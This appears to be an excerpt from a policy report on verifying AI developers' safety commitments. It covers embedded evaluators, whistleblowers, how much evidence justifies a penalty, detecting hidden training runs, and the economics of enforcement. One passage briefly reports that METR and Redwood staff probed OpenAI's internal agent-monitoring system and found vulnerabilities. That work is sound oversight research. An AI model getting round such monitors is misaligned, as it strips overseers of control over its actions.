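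In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. This was a large change from 2024, when *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

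The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay reporting that a company skipped a promised test.

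Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the three arrangements whose public terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly criticise |
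| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including some unreleased ones, training data and flagged behaviour; OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, records of earlier test runs and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can publish nothing on models used only internally |

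OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help find faults during training. It will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to technical assistance than to monitoring.

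Anthropic has largely kept its pledge so far, although METR cannot see the architecture of the models it assesses, and no other evaluator has the same level of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and have limited contact with staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with choosing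 credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to. He also notes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Since that pledge had no deadline, OpenAI can still keep it, but an overseer should record it as unmet until then.

The Transluce agreement's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. Outsiders can test a released model, but they know very little about the models a company uses privately, sometimes to help develop the next ones. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question the company's executives. This helps with internal accountability, but the public can't check the findings.

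Even limited embedding can be productive. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. They probably could not have done this from outside. Evaluators who stay longer can also follow training as it happens and question the people making decisions, but they may come to like their hosts or depend on them for information. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can compel a bank to act, while METR can only publish its findings.

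### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a skipped test or a misleading report that no auditor would think to look for. Employees already have access, so an overseer needs only a secure way to hear from them and a way to check what they say. Auditors can use a tip to decide where to look, and documents that an employee provides may be enough to prove a breach. But one employee sees only part of a large company and may misunderstand a decision or have a grudge.

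Perhaps more often, employees say nothing. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, high pay, and the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Staff may also keep quiet together when everyone gains from a launch.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees shortly after the September pledges probably increased these fears. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the company said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but the effect on other staff depends mostly on what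 those staff believe happened.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research may discourage employees further. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that they have a process for getting its response to what they learn informally. The company has some reason to want these terms, since a casual remark can be wrong. But an employee who wants to report a manager will not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand.

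A better arrangement would let evaluators choose whom to interview, including some at random, and speak to them privately. If dozens of employees are routinely interviewed, management cannot easily infer who raised a problem. The company could still correct factual errors before publication without learning where a claim came from. METR has proposed private interviews with staff as a standard condition for this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

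### How far to trust an alarm

None of these methods is perfectly reliable, so an overseer has to decide how much evidence justifies each response. Suppose 10% of developers are in breach of a promise, and a check catches 80% of breaches but also wrongly flags 10% of compliant developers. In 1,000 checks, 100 would involve a developer in breach, and 80 of these would raise an alarm. Of the 900 checks on compliant developers, 90 would also raise an alarm. Only 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, would be correct. An overseer that issued a fine after every alarm would therefore fine compliant developers more often than developers in breach.

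If a second, independent check with the same accuracy followed every alarm, it would confirm 64 of the 80 correct alarms but only 9 of the 90 false ones, so 64 of the 73 developers with two alarms (88%) would be in breach. However, the two checks together would catch only 64 of the 100 breaches. An overseer should therefore also respond to single alarms, but mildly.

| Evidence | Chance of a breach | Reasonable response |
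|---|---|---|
| The check raises no alarm | 2% | Continue routine monitoring |
| One alarm | 47% | Ask for an explanation, require the developer to keep its records, offer help if the promise was unclear, and order a second check |
| Two independent alarms | 88% | Issue a formal finding with a deadline to correct the breach, and hold back the affected release if the breach concerns its safety |
| Three independent alarms, or documents that prove the breach | 98% or more | Impose a financial penalty |

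These figures depend heavily on the two checks being independent. If both relied on the same misleading company document, so that the second repeated half of the first's false alarms, an alarm from both would be right only 59% of the time. Two audit firms that read the same documents may add little to each other, whereas an employee's account and a sample of computer logs probably add a lot.

The figures also depend on how common breaches are. If 40% of developers were in breach, about the share of Seoul signatories without a full safety framework, a single alarm from the same check would be correct 84% of the time. An overseer should therefore estimate the breach rate separately for each promise and revise it as it gets results.

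The overseer should also weigh the possible harm. If one alarm suggests that thieves could reach a model's weights, the overseer should ask the developer to secure the weights immediately, even though the alarm is probably false. Waiting for a second check could give the thieves time to act, whereas an unnecessary precaution would delay a compliant developer by a few days. The overseer can wait for stronger evidence before imposing a fine.

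## Detecting hidden training runs

Suppose a developer promises to test every model it trains with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It gives its auditor a list of five such models, and the auditor confirms that the developer tested all five. If the developer trained a sixth and neither listed nor tested it, the developer has broken its promise even though the auditor's report is accurate. Promises to pause training, protect weights or publish safety reports have the same weakness, because an overseer can check them only for models it knows about.

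A hidden training run is one that falls under a commitment but that the developer does not disclose to those monitoring compliance. A developer could hide a run in an undeclared data centre, carry it out in a declared data centre but leave it out of the records, or declare it but describe it falsely, for instance by understating the training compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way.

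No single kind of evidence covers every case. Satellite images may reveal an undeclared building, but they don't show what the chips inside a declared one are computing. Repeating part of a training run can expose a false description of it, but only if the developer declared the run.

### How many chips a run needs

Overseers have a chance of finding hidden runs mainly because large ones need thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A simple formula gives the number:

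chips = training compute ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation therefore needs:

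10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a thousand H100s at roughly 1 MW, so these chips would draw about 29 MW. Cooling and other equipment could bring the whole data centre to around 40 MW.

The formula worked well in at least one real case. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study by Unemployment Labs, applied it to DeepSeek-V3 with 35% utilisation and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. At 35%, the run in the example would need about 33,000 chips instead of 29,000, so the exact utilisation matters fairly little.

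Training methods matter much more. If better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to a ninth, the developer needs only about 3,200 chips and 4 or 5 MW of power. An overseer still looking for 40 MW sites would miss the run, even though the resulting model would be just as dangerous.

### Finding chips and data centres

Chip sales records are a good place to start because few companies make the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An overseer could in principle register every new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

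Nobody runs such a registry today, but the research organisation Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. These chips are probably scattered among many ordinary owners, but a million would be enough for more than thirty runs like the one in the example.

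Sales records also go out of date when chips change hands. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, but *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports that racks of them turned up in a Chinese data centre. Two Chinese firms had installed them in Shanghai, according to *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (Raw Story, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. An overseer with a list of Nvidia's customers would not have known the chips were there. It would have needed to check regularly that each chip was still where its owner said.

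Satellite images can reveal a large data centre because its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment increasingly resembles the rooftop equipment of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The 40 MW site in the example is therefore large enough to find, but the site with 3,200 chips probably is not.

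Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they cannot show whether a developer has declared it to its overseer. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* uses thousands of satellite images to track the construction of more than a thousand American data centres. It estimates that 65 GW of capacity is operating in the United States and another 58 GW is under construction. A 40 MW site is about 0.06% of the operating total. To find undeclared sites, someone has to compare the images with the companies' declarations, building by building.

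Electricity records help to narrow the search. A training cluster draws a lot of power steadily, day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run continuously, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The overseer also needs utilities to hand over their records. Power data are most useful when combined with satellite images, because a site that looks ordinary in one may look unusual in the other.

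Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which track how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can charge for them. The run in the example would take about 69 million chip-hours, which a provider could notice without reading the customer's code or data. But each provider sees only its own customers, so someone would have to combine the providers' reports. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it.

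These records already exist, but a general duty to report them is still mostly a proposal. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came closest in the United States. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that the order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The thresholds were poorly matched, because a data centre needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the second, but one less than a third of that size could have trained a model above the first in 100 days.

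### Checking what known chips do

Even a complete map of the world's data centres would not reveal which models the companies train in them. Shavit proposed a solution in 2023 that later designs draw on heavily. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip and records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short string that would come out differently if the weights were different.
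2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that would have led to those weights. The inspectors repeat parts of the training to see whether it does.

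Inspectors need to check only a small fraction of a developer's chips to have a good chance of detecting a hidden training run. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 29,000 of them (2.9%) for a hidden run. If every chip involved holds evidence of the run, a random sample of about 80 chips has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. For a hidden run on 3,200 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 720 for the same chance, which is still manageable. Shavit shows that extending the run so that it needs fewer chips barely helps the developer, because inspectors then have more opportunities to sample each chip.

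Searching the whole world takes much more work. Shavit estimated that finding any run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days, among ten million chips, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The ten million chips were a projection, more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, about twice the projection, so the search would need roughly twice as many inspectors.

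Several parts of the design remain unsolved. Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, so inspectors must rely on samples. Two honest runs of the same program may also differ slightly. Researchers still need tests that reliably expose a forged transcript. Inspectors would also need a way to distinguish training from other work done on the chips, such as climate modelling. When Shavit wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

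#### Compute accounting

A less ambitious approach is compute accounting, in which a company records everything its chips do, lets an outsider check the records, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach for agreements between countries, and it suits companies at least as well.

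Two proposals from November 2026 apply the idea to developers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could produce such a report by logging every job's chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose, and then publishing the totals.

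Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. Whether that is enough to detect a hidden run depends on the size of the company and of the run. Over 100 days, the run that needs 29,000 chips would use 29% of the chip-hours of a company with 100,000 chips, far more than a 6% error could conceal. After the ninefold gain in efficiency, the run would use 3.2%, which the error could conceal. For a company with a million chips, even the original run would use only 2.9%.

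Compute accounting can rule out a hidden run on the scale of a company's largest projects, but not yet a much smaller one. Companies could start doing it now, with records they mostly need anyway to manage expensive hardware. An auditor could check the compute totals against electricity bills and the number of chips on site.

#### Proof from the hardware

Companies can alter ordinary logs, so engineers want to use the hardware to verify them. In hardware-based attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the chip's owner should not be able to extract. Some AI chips already have such features because customers want to protect their data from cloud providers.

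Those features are harder to protect when the suspect owns the chip, because an owner has unlimited physical access to it. Shavit notes that hardware specialists generally consider a chip's defences breakable in those conditions, so he combines attestation with physical inspections. Baker and colleagues also discuss external devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but they too need more research.

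*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a separate security processor to each AI chip. Rival countries would need to trust the processor, so each might build one of two redundant parts that have to agree before the chip can work. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Inspections at this rate would be a useful deterrent to large-scale sabotage but weak protection against a few compromised devices.

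In August 2026, TIME profiled engineers working on this kind of technology (Perrigo, 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). David (in Somerville) concluded in December that the technology is not ready (2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*). He describes himself as a non-expert, but Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, had reached the same view of the technical methods in earlier years. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

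Some researchers would start with the easier task of proving that chips only run permitted models and train nothing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that this could support a complete pause on training. But most voluntary commitments allow training under certain conditions, so an overseer has to check what kind of training takes place, which Lui considers harder.

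### Insiders and finished models

Employees can reveal any kind of hidden run. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and staff interviews almost as simple, but they don't know how well either would work against a determined organisation. That depends on how many people must know about the run and how loyal they are. Better training methods weaken this evidence too, because a run on 3,200 chips probably involves fewer people than one on 29,000.

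A finished model can also contain clues about which chips its developer used. Unemployment Labs looked for traces of a model's random starting weights, which differ slightly between types of chip. Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whereas earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware.

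This is strong evidence of which chips the companies used to create the initial weights. It suggests, but does not prove, that they also trained the models on Blackwell chips. It cannot show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The method works only after the developer has published the weights, and it may work less well now that developers know about it. For voluntary commitments, its main use would be to catch a false description of a run that an overseer already knows about.

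| Method | What it can reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chips with no known owner, and so possible undeclared data centres | Partly works today; a full registry is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres above about 10 MW | Works today |
| Electricity records | Undeclared data centres, in combination with other evidence | Works where utilities cooperate |
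| Reports from cloud providers | Undeclared use of rented chips | The records exist; a general duty to report them is a proposal |
| Compute accounting | Large undeclared runs in declared data centres | Companies could start now; a version that withstands determined cheating is a proposal |
| Stored fingerprints and repeated training | Undeclared use and false descriptions | Proposal |
| Hardware-based attestation | Undeclared use and false descriptions | Basic features exist; a version that withstands a hostile owner is a proposal |
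| Insiders | All kinds of hidden run | Works today, with unknown reliability |
| Analysis of published weights | False claims about the chips used | New; one detailed study |

### The enforcement breaking point

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, complete control of AI chips would require an overseer to stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find any existing chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed international agreements by these three tasks and found that the proposals concentrate on monitored data centres and give less attention to the other two tasks.

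They also estimate each measure's enforcement breaking point, which is the level of compute, or an equivalent measure such as the number of chips, below which it stops working. For finding existing chips, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100s. Larger data centres are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. If the owner conceals the site, they cannot rule out that data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would also go undetected.

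Koopmanschap and Barten think the other two tasks are less affected as training runs get smaller. An inspector in a monitored data centre can check every chip, whether a run uses a hundred or a hundred thousand, and can shut the building down as a last resort. New chips still come from a handful of factories. This is technically plausible, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and no frontier developer has agreed to permanent inspectors with the power to switch off its chips.

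The chip formula shows where different thresholds fall relative to this breaking point. The table uses 100 days, 40% utilisation and the same cooling allowance as before.

| Training compute | H100-class chips | Power | Likely result of a satellite search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | Found, and difficult to conceal |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Found, unless the owner conceals it |
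| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably missed |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Almost certainly missed |

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A run of that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably, as are the Chinese runs that Unemployment Labs studied, which it estimates took between 500 and 3,000 chips each. Of the four agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's review that set a strict limit on training compute, two set it at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and one at 10<sup>24</sup>. Detecting violations of the two lower limits would require a much better method than satellites.

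The figure of 10,000 H100s is rough. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it is based on one analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

#### How fast the target shrinks

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of its speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one capability scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given level falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. For models with the most efficient training methods of their time, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

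The ninefold gain in the example could thus take one year. At sixfold a year it would take about fifteen months, and at twofold a little over three years. To keep covering the same capability, an overseer would have to lower its threshold at a similar pace, and on any of these central estimates the threshold would fall below the breaking point within a few years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think that small runs benefit less from better algorithms. An earlier study estimated a gain of 22,000 times over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. The new experiments suggest that for very small runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain could be only about twentyfold over the decade, which is less than the gain from better hardware. But even the run on 3,200 chips is about a billion times larger than that, so the finding is little reassurance. It is more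 useful as a warning that progress is uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. If an overseer adjusts a threshold by a fixed percentage each year, it could be badly wrong after the next such change.

A good counterargument is that the most advanced models are getting easier to detect. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shavit argues that society most needs time to adapt to models near the frontier, and that their training runs will probably remain easy to find. This supports using compute thresholds for promises about a company's most capable model, but it doesn't help with promises about a fixed danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon.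 Once a frontier model has that ability, the training run needed to reproduce it gets smaller and harder to detect each year.

### What a compute threshold misses

Thresholds also depend on how compute is counted. Caputo warned in early 2025 that compute-based laws assume capability comes mainly from pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. The continued growth of the largest runs makes that doubtful, but his criticism of the thresholds still holds because developers now get a lot of capability in other ways.

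After pretraining, reinforcement learning has the model make many attempts at each task. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The total is above 10<sup>26</sup>, but neither phase is on its own. Whether the commitment applies depends on whether it counts both phases and includes the compute used to generate the attempts. Generating attempts also looks much like serving customers, so an auditor who classifies jobs by what the chips are doing could mistake this part of training for customer use. The commitment should count all the compute that went into the model, including any earlier version it started from.

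Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the stronger model's training, though its own training may use little compute. The threshold could also count the stronger model's compute, but it would then cover thousands of harmless small models trained partly on AI-generated text. A capability test is a better trigger, but the overseer has to know that the model exists before anyone can test it.

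Many commitments take effect when a company releases a model to the public, so a model that only its own staff use may never trigger them. Such a model still matters because the company may use it to develop successors, or a thief may steal its weights. A commitment could instead take effect when training ends or when staff first use the model. Lifland argues that even a rule against early internal use needs compute accounting, because a company could otherwise break it on unmonitored chips.

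Compute is still a useful measure because an overseer can estimate it before a model is finished and without seeing any secrets. It is best to use a compute threshold to choose which runs to examine more closely, and to test the model to judge how dangerous it is.

### Companies and states

How hard it is to hide a training run depends on who is looking for it. A government overseeing its own companies can demand business records, send inspectors, question employees under oath and punish anyone who lies. It can also compare what a developer declares with what chip sellers, utilities and builders report. Shavit, like Brundage and colleagues, would count a refused inspection against the company.

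An American frontier developer would have little reason to build a secret data centre, because it could hide a training run much more cheaply among the thousands of legitimate jobs in its declared ones. For American companies' commitments, compute accounting therefore matters more than satellite imagery. The overseer could begin with a complete list of each company's data centres and rented chips, then ask the company to explain how it used its chip-hours. Evaluators who already work inside a company, such as METR at Anthropic, could check a sample of these explanations if their agreements let them see the logs.

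A state that hides training from another state has far more options. It controls its own airspace and can tell its utilities not to cooperate. It can pressure employees to stay silent, and Shavit points out that it could make several companies contribute chips to the same run. It may also have intelligence agencies that can tamper with monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart design for such opponents and conclude that most of the methods they review need years of research. They are more optimistic about physical inspections, which can often replace missing technology, but a state must agree to let inspectors in.

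DeepSeek's case shows how uncertain the evidence can be without such access. In February 2026 a senior US official claimed that the company had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and had likely used distillation from American models. The official would not say how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nine months later, Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights of two DeepSeek models from April.

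The two pieces of evidence came from different kinds of source and support the same conclusion, which makes the claim about the chips considerably more believable. Neither confirms the location. The US government may know more, but as Baker and colleagues note, intelligence is difficult for third parties to verify, so it may persuade only the government that collected it. The forensic evidence was public and others could check it, but it appeared seven months after DeepSeek released the models.

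## How escalating penalties change a developer's choice

No monitoring method is certain to catch a breach. How good the monitoring has to be depends on what a developer gains by breaking its promise and what it loses if the overseer finds out.

### A single fine

Suppose skipping a month of promised safety tests lets a developer launch before its main rival and earn an extra $300 million. (The amounts, probabilities and deadlines in these examples are illustrative, unless they come from a named source.) A developer that cares only about money will comply if

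p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance that the overseer detects the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter this breach even if detection were certain, because the developer would still come out $299 million ahead. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter it once the chance of detection reached 25%, because the expected fine would then equal the developer's $300 million gain. If the chance were only 5%, as it might be for a small hidden training run, the fine would have to be $6 billion.

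Real developers also care about their reputations and keeping their staff, so some will comply even when this calculation favors noncompliance. But a system that relies on these motives works least well on the developers that most need it.

### Losing good standing

An overseer that cannot impose billion-dollar fines may still be able to withdraw good standing, the status of a developer treated as compliant, along with benefits such as lighter inspection or legal protection. Suppose those benefits are worth b a year and a developer caught in a breach loses them for T years. The developer values money less the later it comes, so each year's loss counts for only a fraction δ of the loss in the year before. It will now comply if

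p × [F + b(1 − δ<sup>T</sup>)/(1 − δ)] ≥ G

Suppose a developer caught in a breach is fined $1 million and excluded for five years from benefits worth $200 million a year. With δ = 0.9, it loses $200 million in the first year, then the equivalent of $180 million, $162 million, $146 million and $131 million. The total penalty is about $820 million, almost all of it from the exclusion, so a 37% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach worth $300 million to the developer.

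A developer that expects someone to win the AI race within two or three years cares much less about the later losses. With δ = 0.5, the same exclusion costs it only about $389 million, and the required chance of detection is 77%. The table shows how the required chance changes with the length of the exclusion.

| Length of exclusion | Patient developer (δ = 0.9) | Impatient developer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
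| 1 year | Not deterred even if detection is certain | Not deterred even if detection is certain |
| 3 years | 55% | 85% |
| 5 years | 37% | 77% |
| Permanent | 15% | 75% |

Longer exclusions work well on patient developers but have very little effect on impatient ones. For an impatient developer, even a permanent exclusion lowers the required chance only from 77% to 75%. An immediate penalty works better. If the overseer also held back the developer's next launch, immediately costing it $500 million, a five-year exclusion would deter it at a 34% chance.

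All this assumes that good standing is worth $200 million a year. A certificate alone would not be worth that much, so the benefits would have to be something like protection from lawsuits or access to large government contracts.

### Harrington's two groups

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, wanted to explain why most companies seemed to comply with American environmental rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from a limited fine by treating companies differently according to their compliance records.

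*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) models a regulator that puts companies into an ordinary group or a target group. The target group faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A company moves into the target group when an inspector finds a violation. It can leave only after an inspector finds it in compliance, and even then it may have to wait.

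Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer $100 million a year, and the largest possible fine is also $100 million. If the overseer treated every developer alike, it would have to inspect each one every year to make compliance worthwhile. Now suppose it uses two groups:

- In the ordinary group, it inspects a developer with a probability of 10% a year and imposes no fine. A developer found in violation moves to the target group.
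- In the target group, it inspects with a probability of 50% and imposes the full fine for a violation. A developer found in compliance has an even chance of returning to the ordinary group.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a developer that always violates in the target group stays there forever and expects to pay $50 million a year in fines, a present value of $500 million. If it complies while in the target group, it pays $100 million a year there but sometimes moves to the ordinary group, where it pays nothing. The present value of its total cost is about $458 million, so it complies even though a year of compliance costs twice the expected annual fine.

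The developer violates again as soon as it returns to the ordinary group. In this example it spends about 29% of its time in the target group, so it keeps its promise about 29% of the time. Friesen shows that, in general, targeting doesn't help a regulator that wants full compliance. The expected fine in the ordinary group still has to exceed the cost of complying, as in a one-off decision. A company that would comply in both groups loses nothing by moving between them, so the threat of being moved gives it no extra reason to comply.

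Partial compliance may be tolerable for paperwork deadlines, but not for the security of model weights. The threat of losing good standing can get around the limit because the loss harms a developer whether or not it complies afterwards. Losing good standing should therefore have consequences that affect even a developer that later complies, such as on-site inspections and slower launch approvals, as well as higher fines for the next breach.

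Friesen also derives a cheaper scheme in which the regulator moves companies into the target group at random and inspects nobody in the ordinary group. It works only when the regulator will accept fairly low compliance or when complying is cheap compared with the fine. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an overseer can afford to inspect them all, though it could still choose at random which of them gets a deeper audit.

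There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Harrington's result. Raymond (1999) points out that it depends on all companies being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. Neither condition holds for AI developers. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on people in a laboratory and found that they changed their behaviour less sharply than it predicts. A required detection chance of 37% is therefore better read as the middle of a range over which compliance rises gradually than as a threshold at which it jumps.

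*Regulatory dealing* offers another possible answer to the puzzle, a model in which a regulator deliberately tolerates some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere. An AI overseer might do the same, ignoring a late model card from a developer that is improving the security of its weights. That could be a good bargain, but outsiders would struggle to tell such an overseer from one that has stopped enforcing.

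### A race between two developers

Unlike AI developers, Harrington's companies don't compete with each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. In each round, each developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs money and is slower. In the main example, unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize for finishing first far outweighs the earnings along the way. A winner that played unsafe may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

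Let r be the risk of disaster for a developer that always plays unsafe. Two safe developers share the prize. So do two unsafe ones, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. The safe pair does better if

1 > 1.5 × (1 − r)

which means a risk above 33%.

Competition sets a higher bar. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safe play pays better only if

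½ > 1.5 × (1 − r) × (1 + ½)

which means a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both played safe, but each has a reason not to.

Han and colleagues then add punishment, which slows the offender. Either the rival imposes it and loses some speed of its own, or an outside institution such as the European Union imposes it. The researchers compare punishing all unsafe play with a voluntary system, in which two developers may agree beforehand to play safe and only a developer that breaks the agreement is punished.

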